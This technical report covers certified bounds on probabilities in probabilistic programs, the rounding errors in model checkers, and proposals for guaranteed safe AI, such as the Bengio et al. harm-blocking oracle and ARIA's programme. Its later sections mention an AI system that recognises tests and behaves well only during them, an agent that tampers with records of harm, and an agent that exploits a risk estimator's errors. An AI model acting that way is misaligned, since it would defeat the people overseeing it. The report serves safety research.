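P(φ given ψ) = P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ).

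In one example, a variable x switches at random between 0 and 1, and y counts the steps on which x is 1. Ordinary posterior inference can find the probability that x is 1 at the end, given that y is above 0. With the new framework, one can also ask whether x was 1 throughout the run. For programs that stop, the framework treats the final state as repeating forever.

The method translates each property into an automaton that accepts a run if the run visits certain states only finitely often and certain others infinitely often. One counter tracks the number of visits to the first set of states, and another tracks the number of consecutive steps without a visit to the second set. The tool, TPInfer, then uses supermartingale-style functions called barrier certificates to bound the probability that a counter ever exceeds a limit k.

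An upper bound on the probability of at most k visits may not be an upper bound on the probability of finitely many visits, because some runs may make more than k visits and then stop. The paper's theorem deals with this by letting k approach the largest number of visits any run makes, assuming that this number is finite.

The theorem also multiplies the bounds for the two requirements to get bounds for the whole property. This is correct if the requirements are independent or one of them is certain, but not in general. Under the theorem's assumption, every run meets both requirements, so both probabilities are 1 and multiplying them gives the correct result. The experiments concern properties with much lower probabilities, for which the Fréchet bounds would be safe because they hold even when the requirements are dependent.

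The evaluation covered 16 properties of five programs with unbounded loops. Each took between 17 minutes and eight hours. All the simulated probabilities in the main results were within the reported bounds, but the posterior intervals are often wide. The table below divides the paper's unnormalised bounds and, in the last column, its simulated probabilities:

| Property, given the evidence | Property and evidence | Evidence | Quotient | Simulated |
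|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is always 1, given that y ever exceeds 0 | [0.095, 0.191] | [0.270, 0.362] | [0.26, 0.71] | 0.35 |
| x stays at 5 or below, given that n reaches 4 | [0.095, 0.250] | [0.020, 0.110] | [0.86, 12.7] | 0.98 |
| x becomes 1 while n ≤ 2, given that it does so while n ≤ 3 | [0.866, 0.950] | [0.936, 0.977] | [0.89, 1.01] | 0.93 |

In the second row, the evidence isn't rare, with a probability of about 0.11. But the lower bound on that probability is only 0.020, so the upper quotient is 12.7. Part of this looseness is avoidable. Any run that satisfies both the property and the evidence also satisfies the evidence, so the lower bound of 0.095 on their joint probability is also a lower bound on the probability of the evidence. For the same reason, the upper bound of 0.110 on the probability of the evidence also applies to the joint probability. These two corrections reduce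 the upper quotient to 1.16, which is still uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

In the third row, both unnormalised intervals are less than 0.09 wide, but the quotient exceeds 1, and the paper reports an upper bound of 1. A separate certificate for the complement would help by bounding the probability that x becomes 1 while n ≤ 3 but not while n ≤ 2, which is about 0.06 in the simulation. Even a lower bound of 0.03 on this probability would reduce the upper bound on the posterior to 0.950/(0.950 + 0.030), or about 0.97 (own calculation).

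Numerical errors are a further concern. When the researchers varied k for one property with a simulated probability of 0.5, the tool returned lower bounds of 0.5077 and 0.5020. They attribute this to the solver's limited precision and say that such cases don't affect the soundness of the method. If the true probability is 0.5, both bounds are false. An excess of 0.0077 changes little when the evidence is common, but dividing it by an evidence probability of 0.001 would turn it into 7.7.

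## Rounding errors in computed bounds

Numerical errors like the 0.0077 in TPInfer's lower bound can make a bound false even when the theorem behind it is correct. The analysis tool may round a bound to the wrong side of the true value. Even a tool that avoids this may treat the program's variables as real numbers, although the program runs on numbers of limited precision and so behaves slightly differently.

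### Precision near 0 and near 1

Most numerical software uses doubles, the 64-bit floating-point numbers of the IEEE 754 standard. A double represents a number as d · 2ᵉ, with 52 bits for the digits d, 11 for the exponent e and one for the sign. Small doubles are much closer together than large ones. Neighbouring doubles are 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) apart between 1/2 and 1, but only about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ apart near 10⁻⁹.

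Many simple numbers, such as 1/10, fall between two doubles, so the computer rounds them, and it rounds again after most operations. Each error is tiny, but errors can accumulate. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) gives the example of an American missile battery that measured time by multiplying a clock's count by a rounded value of 1/10. After 100 hours, its estimate of an incoming missile's position was off by more than half a kilometre. It failed to intercept the missile, and 28 people died.

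For rare events, subtraction from 1 is the most damaging operation. Suppose we raise the walk's upper barrier from 20 to 40. The probability of harm from position 1 falls to 2/(3⁴⁰ − 1), or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a tool adds the probabilities of the runs that end at 0, the total should be 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the nearest double is 1. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0, so the tool would report that harm is impossible (own calculation).

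Adding up the harmful runs directly avoids this because every number in that calculation is positive, so nothing cancels. If we follow the walk for 1,000 steps, about 3,000 rounding errors can affect the result, each with a relative size of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The total is therefore correct to about 12 digits.

The formula for the residual mass, R = 1 − low(all outcomes), has the same weakness. With improbable evidence, R may have to be as small as 10⁻¹⁵, which is only nine times the spacing of doubles just below 1. A tool that uses doubles should add up the probabilities of the states still inside the loop instead of subtracting from 1. Diabolo can safely subtract because, as Zaiser and colleagues explain, it uses exact fractions rather than floating-point numbers.

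Exact fractions can take a lot of memory in long calculations. Each step of the walk can multiply the denominators by 4, which adds two bits. After a million steps, a single probability could take up two million bits instead of 64.

### Rounding in a safe direction

By default, IEEE 754 arithmetic rounds to the nearest double, which may be above or below the exact result. The standard also provides directed rounding, which always rounds up or always rounds down. A tool can therefore round lower bounds down and upper bounds up after every operation. In interval arithmetic, for example, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] becomes

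[a + c rounded down, b + d rounded up]

which always contains the exact sum. The program's constants need the same treatment, so 1/10 becomes an interval between two neighbouring doubles.

Directed rounding makes bounds correct but not necessarily tight. For the walk with its barrier at 40, the rounded lower bound on the probability of ending at 0 is at best 1 − 2⁻⁵³. Subtracting this from 1 gives an upper bound of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the probability of harm, which is correct but about 675 times the actual probability.

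### Solvers that stop too early

Rounding has received the most attention in probabilistic model checking. Its standard algorithm, value iteration, starts from 0 and repeatedly substitutes the current value into an equation like the loop equation, so tools need a rule for when to stop. According to Hartmanns, tools for roughly a decade stopped as soon as two successive values differed by less than a small ε. Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that the reported value can then be much further than ε from the true value.

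Even in exact arithmetic, a tool can stop iterating far from the true probability. Suppose each iteration of a loop ends in harm with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸, ends safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. The probability of harm is 1/2. But the first iteration changes the computed value only from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a tool that stops when the change is below ε = 10⁻⁶ would stop there and report 5 × 10⁻⁸. If it tested the relative change instead, it would stop after about 950,000 iterations and report 0.045 (own calculation).

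Interval iteration solves this problem by also computing upper bounds, which start at 1 and decrease. It stops when the upper and lower bounds are close. In the example, their gap falls below 10⁻⁶ only after about 138 million iterations, but the answer is then correct. If a process can stay in a group of states forever, the upper bounds may converge to the wrong value, so the tool first simplifies these groups.

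Ordinary rounding can still make the result of interval iteration wrong. Hartmanns tested a small model in which the probability of reaching a state is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, and asked whether it is at most 1/2. The correct answer is no, but the nearest double is exactly 0.5. The established model checkers PRISM, Storm and mcsta could all give the wrong answer, even with algorithms that their developers call sound. PRISM and Storm gave the right answer when they used exact fractions.

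Hartmanns therefore added directed rounding to interval iteration in mcsta. The new version keeps the model's probabilities as fractions and rounds each one down for the lower bounds and up for the upper bounds. It also rounds the gap up before comparing it with ε. On the small model, it returns "unknown" because the interval extends to both sides of 1/2.

Rounding outwards can stop the bounds from moving before the gap reaches ε. The new version then ends the calculation and returns an interval wider than ε, because it would otherwise run forever. Without a second bound, a value that has stopped changing is no evidence of accuracy. In a 2020 competition, mcsta ran value iteration with ordinary rounding until the values stopped changing, and in 9 of 44 cases the error in the result was larger than the competition allowed.

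### The cost of directed rounding

The slowdown from directed rounding depends mainly on how the processor sets the rounding direction. Older instructions read it from a control register, which interval iteration has to change twice for every state in every iteration. Even a small model can require many changes, since one benchmark with only 41 states takes seven million iterations.

Hartmanns compared several implementations on 31 benchmarks. On a recent Intel laptop running Windows, changing the rounding direction with the standard C function made the calculation far slower, while using direct machine instructions only about doubled the running time. Updating all the lower bounds before all the upper bounds reduces the number of changes to two per iteration. Directed rounding then added almost no running time, but the new update order was itself up to twice as slow as the old one. Newer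 AVX-512 instructions each specify their own rounding direction, and using them almost eliminated the slowdown.

Java, C# and Python don't let programs choose the rounding direction. C does, but the GCC compiler may calculate a value once and reuse it after the direction has changed. The upper and lower bounds would then share a rounding error. Hartmanns had to inspect the compiled code to rule this out.

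### A verified implementation

A correct algorithm can also have a faulty proof or faulty code. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the published description of another sound algorithm contained an omission that affected only one of 78 test models. The paper uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify interval iteration from its mathematical definition down to LLVM code, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine instructions.

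The researchers first proved the algorithm correct for real numbers, then replaced each real number with a double known to be below or above it. Every operation must preserve this relationship, but some don't. For instance, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound on 1 × 1 = 1. They therefore allow only non-negative numbers.

If an upper bound on a is at most a lower bound on b, then a is at most b. But if this test fails, a may still be at most b. For example, 4 is an upper bound on 2 and 3 is a lower bound on 5, so the test fails even though 2 is less than 5.

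The final theorem states that the doubles returned by the code enclose the true probability in every state. This holds after any number of iterations, so a mistake in the stopping rule couldn't make the bounds false. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap between the bounds becomes small, because Kohlen and colleagues proved convergence only for real numbers.

In practice, the gap fell below 10⁻⁶ on all 49 benchmarks, which had between a million and 100 million states. The verified code was about as fast as two unverified versions, one with directed rounding and one without. It used about 20% more memory than the version without directed rounding. Earlier verified tools used exact arithmetic and could not match this speed. These experiments don't show how long the gap would take to shrink to the much smaller values needed for a harm threshold of 10⁻⁹.

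Parts of mcsta remain unverified, including the code that reads the model, simplifies it and converts its fractions into doubles. If one of these parts produces an incorrect model, the theorem does not guarantee anything about the original model.

### Checking a numerical certificate exactly

We can check a solver's answer instead of verifying the solver. This is easy with a supermartingale certificate, because the proof depends only on whether the certificate function satisfies the conditions, not on how the solver found it.

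An exact check is particularly important for rare events. Suppose a solver allows each condition to fail by up to 10⁻⁸, and the certificate 3^(x−20) for the original walk is changed to 0 at positions 0 to 3. At position 3, the expected next value is then ¼ · 3⁻¹⁶, about 5.8 × 10⁻⁹, but the supermartingale condition requires it to be at most 0. The solver would accept this violation, and the altered certificate would imply that harm from position 1 is impossible (own calculation).

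An exact check would reject the function. We can leave some slack to help a solver find one that passes. An exponential certificate rˣ⁻²⁰ works for the walk if r/4 + 3/(4r) ≤ 1, which for positive r is equivalent to (r − 1)(r − 3) ≤ 0. A solver might return r = 3.0000001, which fails. If we choose r = 2.999 instead, the product 1.999 × (−0.001) is negative, so the certificate is valid. The bound on harm rises only from 8.60 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 8.66 × 10⁻¹⁰, still below 10⁻⁹.

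Diabolo follows this procedure, but the polynomial-solving tool for posteriors remains exposed to its solvers' numerical errors.

GuBPI's correctness proof also doesn't cover its volume calculations. Beutner and colleagues call its bounds provably correct, but their proof concerns interval arithmetic on real numbers. GuBPI computes volumes with Vinci, a program that polymake's *External Software Overview* and *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* (2018) both describe as using floating-point arithmetic. GuBPI's formulas multiply each volume by the smallest or largest weight, with no allowance for error in the volume.

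Such errors can be larger than the spacing of doubles near 1. Consider the probability that 50 uniform draws add up to at most 25, which is 1/2 by symmetry. One formula for this probability adds and subtracts terms for the corners of a cube. If we combine the corners with the same number of ones, some terms are close to 10 million. Doubles of that size are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding one term can cause an error of nearly 10⁻⁹ (own calculation). Other algorithms may avoid adding and subtracting such large terms. GuBPI's published probabilities have only four decimal places, so an error of this size would seldom matter there, but it could invalidate a proof about a threshold of 10⁻⁹.

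Kohlen and colleagues suggest a similar check for interval iteration, in which a verified program applies one more iteration and confirms that no upper bound rises and no lower bound falls. This proves the upper bounds by Park induction. Proving the lower bounds also requires showing that the equation has only one solution, for the same reason that the mirrored check needs extra conditions. The checker would have to read the whole model, which may limit its speed.

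### Programs that run on floating-point numbers

Even an exact proof about a program with real-valued variables may not hold when the program runs in floating-point arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, a loop that starts at 0 and adds 0.1 until it reaches exactly 1 stops after ten rounds. With doubles, ten additions give 0.9999999999999999, so the loop misses 1 and never stops.

Random draws also change, because a computer picks from finitely many values instead of all the real numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a generator picks k/2³², where k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2³² − 1. A real uniform draw is below 10⁻⁹ with probability 10⁻⁹. But five of the generator's values are below 10⁻⁹, so its probability is 5/2³², or about 1.16 × 10⁻⁹. If this event is harmful, the program meets a harm threshold of 10⁻⁹ with real-valued draws but not with this generator (own calculation).

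Generators with 53 random bits reduce this error but don't remove it. Their smallest positive value is 2⁻⁵³, so they never return a number strictly between 0 and 10⁻¹⁷. Programs often sample an exponential distribution by computing −ln(u) from a uniform draw u. With such a generator, the result can't exceed 36.8 unless u is exactly 0, so the program can't reproduce the distribution's far tail.

We can extend a proof about the exact program to the running one by bounding the difference between their results. If the results never differ by more than e, an upper bound on the probability of the event enlarged by e also holds for the running program. In the triangle program, rounding each real draw down to a multiple of 2⁻³² lowers x + y by at most 2/2³². Whenever the rounded draws satisfy x + y ≤ 1/2, the real draws therefore satisfy x + y ≤ 1/2 + 2/2³², an event with probability 1/8 + 2.3 ×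 10⁻¹⁰. Counting the generator's values gives the running program's probability as 1/8 + 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound holds and is only slightly too large (own calculation).

Kohlen and colleagues note that tools for bounding the worst-case rounding error have little or no support for complicated control flow such as nested loops. Worst-case bounds can also be very pessimistic if the largest errors come from unlikely inputs. Probabilistic round-off analysis addresses this pessimism by bounding the error only on likely runs, for example those whose output falls in a range that has probability 99%. A valid bound on the probability of harm must then add the probability of the excluded runs. Excluding 1% of runs would add 0.01, which is ten million times a threshold of 10⁻⁹.

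Discrete programs can avoid floating-point draws by using random bits. Two fair bits give an event of probability exactly 1/4, and three give a fair die if we draw again whenever one of two chosen combinations comes up. Zaiser and colleagues mention Zar, which translates discrete programs with loops into samplers. A proof checked in Coq shows that these samplers draw from the correct distribution, but any probability estimated from their output still has a statistical error.

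## Certifying that harm stays below a very small threshold

A program can differ from the system it describes by much more than rounding error. This matters most for the boldest proposed use of certified bounds, which is to prove, before anyone switches on a powerful AI system, that it is very unlikely to cause harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. In its proposal, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier's evidence may be a proof that harm is impossible or an upper bound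 on its probability.

The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated search for inputs that cause failures is at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which this report calls a certified bound. Level 10 also requires a proof people can read and check. The supermartingale certificate for the walk would qualify for level 10, since its proof takes two lines. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, at which a verifier tracks how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet examined.

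They suggest probabilistic programs as one way to write the world model. Engineers could write these programs by hand, or language models could write them for human experts to audit. The methods for bounding a program's probabilities could then serve as the verifier.

The paper sets no single harm threshold and says that society should ideally choose one through collective deliberation. In civil aviation, a common target for catastrophic failures is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Because this target is per flight hour, the yearly risk depends on how many hours are flown. If a fleet flies ten million hours a year at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one such failure is about 1% per year (own calculation).

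### What testing can establish

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can provide assurance that harm will stay below a very small threshold. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

Even with perfectly realistic tests, it is hard to verify that a failure probability is very small. If a system fails with probability p per run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about three billion runs without a failure. At one hour per run, this is about 340,000 years of operation, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night (own calculation). A change to the system could make the earlier runs irrelevant.

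A million miles without a test driver's intervention is weak evidence that an autonomous vehicle's failure rate is below one in a million miles, although Dalrymple and colleagues say that the rate is then probably below that threshold. At a rate of exactly one in a million, the vehicle would still complete the test without a failure 37% of the time. Similarly, if we start with a uniform prior on the failure probability and see n successes in a row, the chance of at least one failure in the next n + 1 runs is still 1/2 (own calculations).

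Tests also provide little evidence about what happens under different conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. A deceptive AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

A model can greatly reduce the amount of test data needed, because it lets us use common events as evidence about rare ones. The walk between 0 and 20 meets a harm threshold of 10⁻⁹ if its upward probability is below about 0.2557. Suppose we observe 250,000 steps and a quarter of them go up. If the upward probability were 0.2557 or more, the chance of seeing so few upward steps would be less than 10⁻⁹. These steps come from about 125,000 runs, whereas testing for harm directly would take three billion runs and give only 95% confidence (own calculation).

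This saving depends on the model being right that all steps are independent and have the same upward probability. Suppose a fault makes every step go up in one run in a million. The probability of harm is then at least 10⁻⁶, more than 1,700 times the true probability for the certified walk. The 125,000 test runs would have only about a 12% chance of including such a run.

### How small the certified values are

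Interval methods are still far from certifying a threshold of 10⁻⁹. GuBPI's smallest published nonzero upper bound is 0.0001, which is 100,000 times that threshold. Beutner and colleagues recommend the tool mainly for testing inference software and for programs, including recursive ones, that need guaranteed bounds.

Bounds based on a few moments are also usually too large to certify that harm stays below a very small threshold. For example, the bound for the two-variable program of Kura, Urabe and Hasuo is 0.0684. Diabolo's upper bound on brp_obs, 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, is much closer to such a threshold.

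Exponential supermartingales can give far lower values:

| Event | Lines of code | Variables | Smallest certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hare wins the race | 7 | 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The walk from 1 reaches 20 before 0 | 5 | 1 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ (own calculation) |
| A walk takes over 500 steps to reach 100 | 6 | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| The program of Chatterjee and colleagues exceeds 100 | 4 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ (own calculation) |

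The bounds for the race and the 500-step walk come from Wang and colleagues. All four events require a long series of unlikely steps, and exponential functions work best for such events.

The table therefore shows that a threshold of 10⁻⁹ is achievable for some very small programs. The applications Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind are much larger. A household robot's world model, for example, would have to cover homes with different layouts, a range of tasks and the robot's own limitations. FairSquare timed out even on a small neural network.

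### A correct bound on the wrong program

A tight bound on the walk says nothing about whether its upward probability is really 0.25. If it is 0.30, the probability of harm is

(7/3 − 1)/((7/3)²⁰ − 1) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁸

which is about a hundred times the original value and 58 times the threshold of 10⁻⁹ (own calculation). The change is this large because a harmful run needs at least 19 more upward steps than downward ones, so a small error in each step is multiplied many times. The certificate 3^(x−20) would fail for the new walk, since one step multiplies it by 1.13 on average. But someone who checked it against the old program would find nothing wrong.

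We can include such doubts in a simple sum. Harm happens either while the model is right or while it is wrong, so

total risk ≤ certified bound + probability that the model is wrong.

If we think there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, a certified bound of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of harm lets us conclude only that the total risk is at most about 10⁻³. Tightening the certified bound to 10⁻⁶¹ would lower the bound on total risk by only about 10⁻⁹.

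The true risk may be much lower than this sum, because a system can be safe even if its model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability 10⁻³, and harm then has probability 10⁻⁴, this case adds only 10⁻⁷ to the risk. But the 10⁻⁴ needs separate justification, because the certificate covers only the case in which the model is right.

Even if the model is right, the proof or the tool used to derive the bound may also contain a mistake. A small, independently written proof checker makes such mistakes much less likely. But to defend a total risk of 10⁻⁹, we would have to believe that mistakes in such arguments lead to harm less than once in a billion cases, and nobody has a record of a billion such arguments.

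The specification can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is a vague term, so developers may specify something easier to measure instead. That substitute may match human judgements in ordinary situations but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it. A bound on the probability of violating such a specification could be correct even though the system does serious harm.

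### Replacing exact numbers with ranges

One way to address model error is to make the model deliberately cautious. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should overestimate possible harmful effects where feasible. For human behaviour, which is hard to predict, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the safety property to hold for all of them.

For the walk, we could assume only that the upward probability never exceeds some limit. The exact solution for a walk at that limit is then a valid certificate for all lower probabilities, because it increases with the position, so making upward steps rarer can only lower its expected next value. It remains valid even if the probability changes from step to step or depends on earlier steps. The worst cases are (own calculations):

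| Highest upward probability allowed | Worst-case probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.30 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.35 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.40 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |

Allowing a wider range for the upward probability guards against errors in its value, but the bound quickly becomes too high to be useful as the range widens. Sometimes a design change can recover the lost safety. If the upward probability is at most 0.30, moving the upper barrier from 20 to 25 brings the worst case below 10⁻⁹. The barrier has to be at 50 for the same guarantee if the probability can be as high as 0.40.

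Ranges help only with the errors they include, and none of the ranges in the table includes the fault that makes every step go up. If we allowed this fault in any run, the worst-case probability of harm would be 1. We could instead limit the probability of the fault, but to meet a threshold of 10⁻⁹ we would then need evidence that this probability is below 10⁻⁹.

### Limiting and monitoring deployment

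Another reply is to use the system only where the model is known to be accurate. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, monitors check whether the car's surroundings still match the model's assumptions while the car drives. If they don't, a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings takes over.

A monitor's usefulness depends on how quickly it can detect an error. Suppose the walk's upward probability changes from 0.25 to 0.30. A monitor that records every step would need an average of about 1,100 steps, or about 430 runs, for the evidence to favour 0.30 by a thousand to one. The total probability of harm during those runs would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (own calculation). The monitor would therefore probably detect the change before any harm occurred, although the system would exceed the threshold of 10⁻⁹ per run until then.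 It would not protect against an error that first appeared during the harmful run itself.

A safeguard can also detect danger instead of checking the model. Suppose a second device stops the walk when it first reaches position 10, but fails one time in a thousand. If its failures are independent of the walk's steps, the probability of harm falls a thousandfold, to 5.7 × 10⁻¹³ with the original upward probability and 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ with the higher one (own calculation). The system is then safe enough even though we were wrong about the upward probability.

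Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning for redundant components, such as several kinds of sensor on a vehicle. But independence is an assumption about the world, and it may not hold. For example, a faulty position sensor could send wrong readings to both the walk's controller and the device meant to stop it.

Separate arguments for safety can support each other in the same way. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, both would be wrong only once in a million cases. But the errors probably aren't independent if both arguments rely on the same world model.

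### Comparing designs

Even if absolute probabilities are unreliable, we may still be able to use them to choose the safer of two designs. Sometimes the choice doesn't depend on the uncertain number. For example, a walk with its harmful barrier at 25 is safer than one with the barrier at 20 for any upward probability strictly between 0 and 1.

But a modelling error can also reverse the order. Compare two walks that both start at position 1, and suppose that the upward probability in each model is too low by 0.05 (own calculations):

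| Design | Harm according to the model | Harm after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Upward probability 0.25, barrier at 20 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Upward probability 0.35, barrier at 35 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

According to the model, the second design is safer, but after the correction it is almost six times as dangerous as the first. Comparisons are therefore more reliable than absolute claims only when the same error affects both designs similarly. We can check this by repeating the comparison over a range of plausible values.

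### When the true model is unknown

An agent may have several theories of the world without knowing which is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how the agent could still bound the probability that an action causes harm. The paper proposes blocking an action if a plausible and pessimistic theory gives too high a probability of harm.

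Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the agent updates as it makes observations. If the true theory is among them, the highest harm probability that any theory gives is a safe upper bound. However, the theories will usually include an absurdly pessimistic one, so the agent needs a way to discard implausible theories without discarding the true one.

The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability is a supermartingale, which means that it never increases on average. By the maximal inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its initial value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

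To apply this result, the agent ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory on its list if the theory's posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. As long as it does, the highest harm probability that any listed theory assigns to an action is an upper bound on that action's true harm probability, for every action at every time. This guarantee holds even if the observations aren't independent.

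Here is an example with three theories about the walk (own calculations):

| Upward probability | Prior | Current posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9000 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.0998 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

The agent doesn't know which theory is true, so it has to use the smallest prior, 0.1, when choosing α. With δ = 0.01, α can be just below 0.001, so the agent discards the last theory and gets a bound of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. With δ = 0.001, α must be below 0.0001, so the agent keeps the last theory and the bound rises to 0.05.

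The paper also gives a simpler bound that doesn't require a list. It equals the largest product of a theory's posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.01 in the example, about 170,000 times the bound from the list. Bengio and colleagues point out that the division can push the bound above 1.

Each bound can fail with probability δ, so neither is certified in the sense used so far. To bound the total risk, we have to add δ to the bound on harm. A harm bound of 10⁻⁹ with δ = 0.01 therefore proves only that the total risk is at most about 0.01.

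More data can make δ very small if the list of theories is short. If the true upward probability is 0.25, about 3,700 observed steps are enough on average to discard the other two theories with δ = 10⁻⁹. The bound on harm is then 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the total risk is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ (own calculation).

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove that the harm probability under a single cautious theory eventually becomes an upper bound on the true harm probability. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, so an agent can't use it to tell when the bound has become valid.

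All these results require the true theory to have a positive prior. In the example, they don't cover an upward probability of 0.27 or the fault that makes every step go up. The agent can add more theories, but each then gets a smaller share of the prior. If the true theory's prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α has to be below 10⁻³⁰. The list then includes theories that the evidence has almost completely ruled out, and the one that assigns the highest probability to harm determines the bound.

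Bengio and colleagues tested the approach on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. An unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a limit, the agent dies and the game ends. Otherwise the game ends after 25 actions, or earlier if the safety rule rejects every action.

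With a small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Values in between gave results similar to those from averaging the harm probability over all the theories. The theorem gives no guarantee for these larger values, because α must be below 1/1,024 for any δ below 1.

A rule that accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion allowed many deaths, even when it used the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would kill the agent 93% of the time. The threshold for each action must therefore depend on how many actions the agent will perform.

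The paper also considers an agent that interferes with the records of harm. One theory might predict actual harm and another only recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so observations can't show which is right. With a small enough α, the list will probably contain both. If tampering is harmful according to the first theory, the agent can avoid it even without having seen an example.

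Several problems must be solved before anyone could use the method on a powerful AI system. Bengio and colleagues expect that neural networks would have to estimate the posteriors, and they don't yet know how to correct for the networks' errors. An agent might learn to choose actions whose risk the estimator underestimates, and the probability δ doesn't cover such errors.

### Is an accurate world model possible?

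Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex for an accurate model, and they give three answers.

First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and a policy is proved safe in the model for n steps, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a sound way to include model error, but keeping the total error over 1,000 steps below 10⁻⁹ requires an ε of about 10⁻¹² (own calculation). The formula provides no way to establish that ε is this small.

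They also argue that an AI system would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. But an AI system with a 99% chance of success would be dangerous, and its world model could still be much too inaccurate to prove that the probability of harm is below 10⁻⁹. A planner also needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything that could lead to harm.

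Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because other people can then examine and test the assumptions. It is a reason to use world models alongside other safeguards, but it doesn't make a particular numerical bound more credible.

Producing the proofs is another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees take a lot of specialised work even for fairly simple properties of software. They hope AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science could do much of this work. People wouldn't have to trust these systems, because a small program could check the proofs.

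### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to put the proposal into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann describes the original aim as using frontier AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

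The programme has since changed direction twice. In late 2025, it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme later dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to Ammann, international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

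The main web page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists eight cybersecurity projects, with total funding of £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Neither this page nor the revised plan reports a numerical bound on the probability of harm for any system.

ARIA still funds work on probabilities in other parts of the programme, including theoretical projects on supermartingale certificates and on the quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced another project, which will use the PRISM model checker to evaluate AI systems that analyse business processes. The properties to be verified under Ammann's plan still include upper bounds on harm, measured relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

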